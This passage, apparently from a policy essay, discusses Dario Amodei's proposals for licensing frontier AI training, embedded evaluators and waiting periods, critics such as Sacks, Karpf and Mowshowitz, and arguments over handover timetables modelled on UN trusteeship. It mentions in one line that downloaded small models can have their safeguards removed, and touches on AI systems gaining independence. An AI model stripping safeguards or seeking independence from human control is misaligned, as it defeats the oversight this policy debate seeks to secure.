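Amodei published his essay on the same day and went further by asking for legislation. He wants developers to assess the risks of models they use only internally, and wants the law to require embedded evaluators. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes the stronger parts of the plan. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine the leading models, and the government could block a model's release or even its training. A qualified agency could also hold back models that reached certain levels of capability without matching safeguards. Parekh thinks these powers together come close to a licence to train.

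Amodei's plan would let an agency make a developer stop doing something, whereas the Trusteeship Council could only recommend that Belgium stop. The plan would also require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a new model could help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait, which is a real restriction but much shorter than the one Amodei wants for everyone. Anthropic has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks.

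David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", arguing that large companies could afford the fixed costs of such rules but businesses making many small custom models could not. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, add that safety advocates also worry about small models, because people can download them and remove their safeguards. Sacks's objection is a good reason to limit the heaviest duties to the most capable models, but a weaker reason to have no such duties, since a company able to train one can probably pay for an audit.

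Dave Karpf had already questioned Amodei's motives in September, when Amodei published the first part of his argument. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. In a newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) added that bank examiners are effective only because government penalties back them. The November plan answers much of the point about penalties by asking Congress for enforceable rules. The plan cannot remove Amodei's conflict of interest, but a rule can be sound even if its proposer would profit from it.

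Other critics think Amodei asks for too little. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers Anthropic's own safety standards woefully inadequate and doubts the value of racing to build more powerful AI to set an example. He does support the parts of Amodei's plan that would let states pass stricter laws than the federal one in most areas and let people sue companies for negligence even if they complied with the law.

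The plan has had little political success so far. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic, and eleven weeks after the September essay there were still no new laws. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but a bill would normally still need the president's signature.

Even if Congress passed all of Amodei's plan, the companies would remain in charge of their models indefinitely, under a stronger supervisor.

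### The case against any timetable

Some people would consider that the right outcome. A trust territory's inhabitants had a claim to govern their own country, but nobody has the same kind of claim to a company's model. Most people already live in states that can make laws for companies. On this view, the public needs good regulation for as long as AI is dangerous, and setting a date to hand over control would add nothing.

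A timetable for handing a model over to a public body could also be dangerous. That body might be less careful than the company, or worse at protecting the model from thieves. A government could use the model against its own citizens. Amodei rejects a pause in AI development partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and the same fear counts against a deadline that would force a cautious developer to give up its system regardless of who would receive it. Few people would want the AI systems themselves to gain independence either. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has called for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI.

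These are strong arguments against promising to transfer a model on a set date. They are weaker arguments for leaving a steward's position open-ended, because the governments that refused target dates in 1946 and 1952 also said nobody could predict when a handover would be safe. A fixed date for review would avoid much of the danger. For example, a developer's permission to train the most capable models could expire after a year unless a public authority renewed it after hearing from evaluators, employees and people with complaints. The developer would have to make its case again each year, but the authority would not have to take over the model or give it to anyone.
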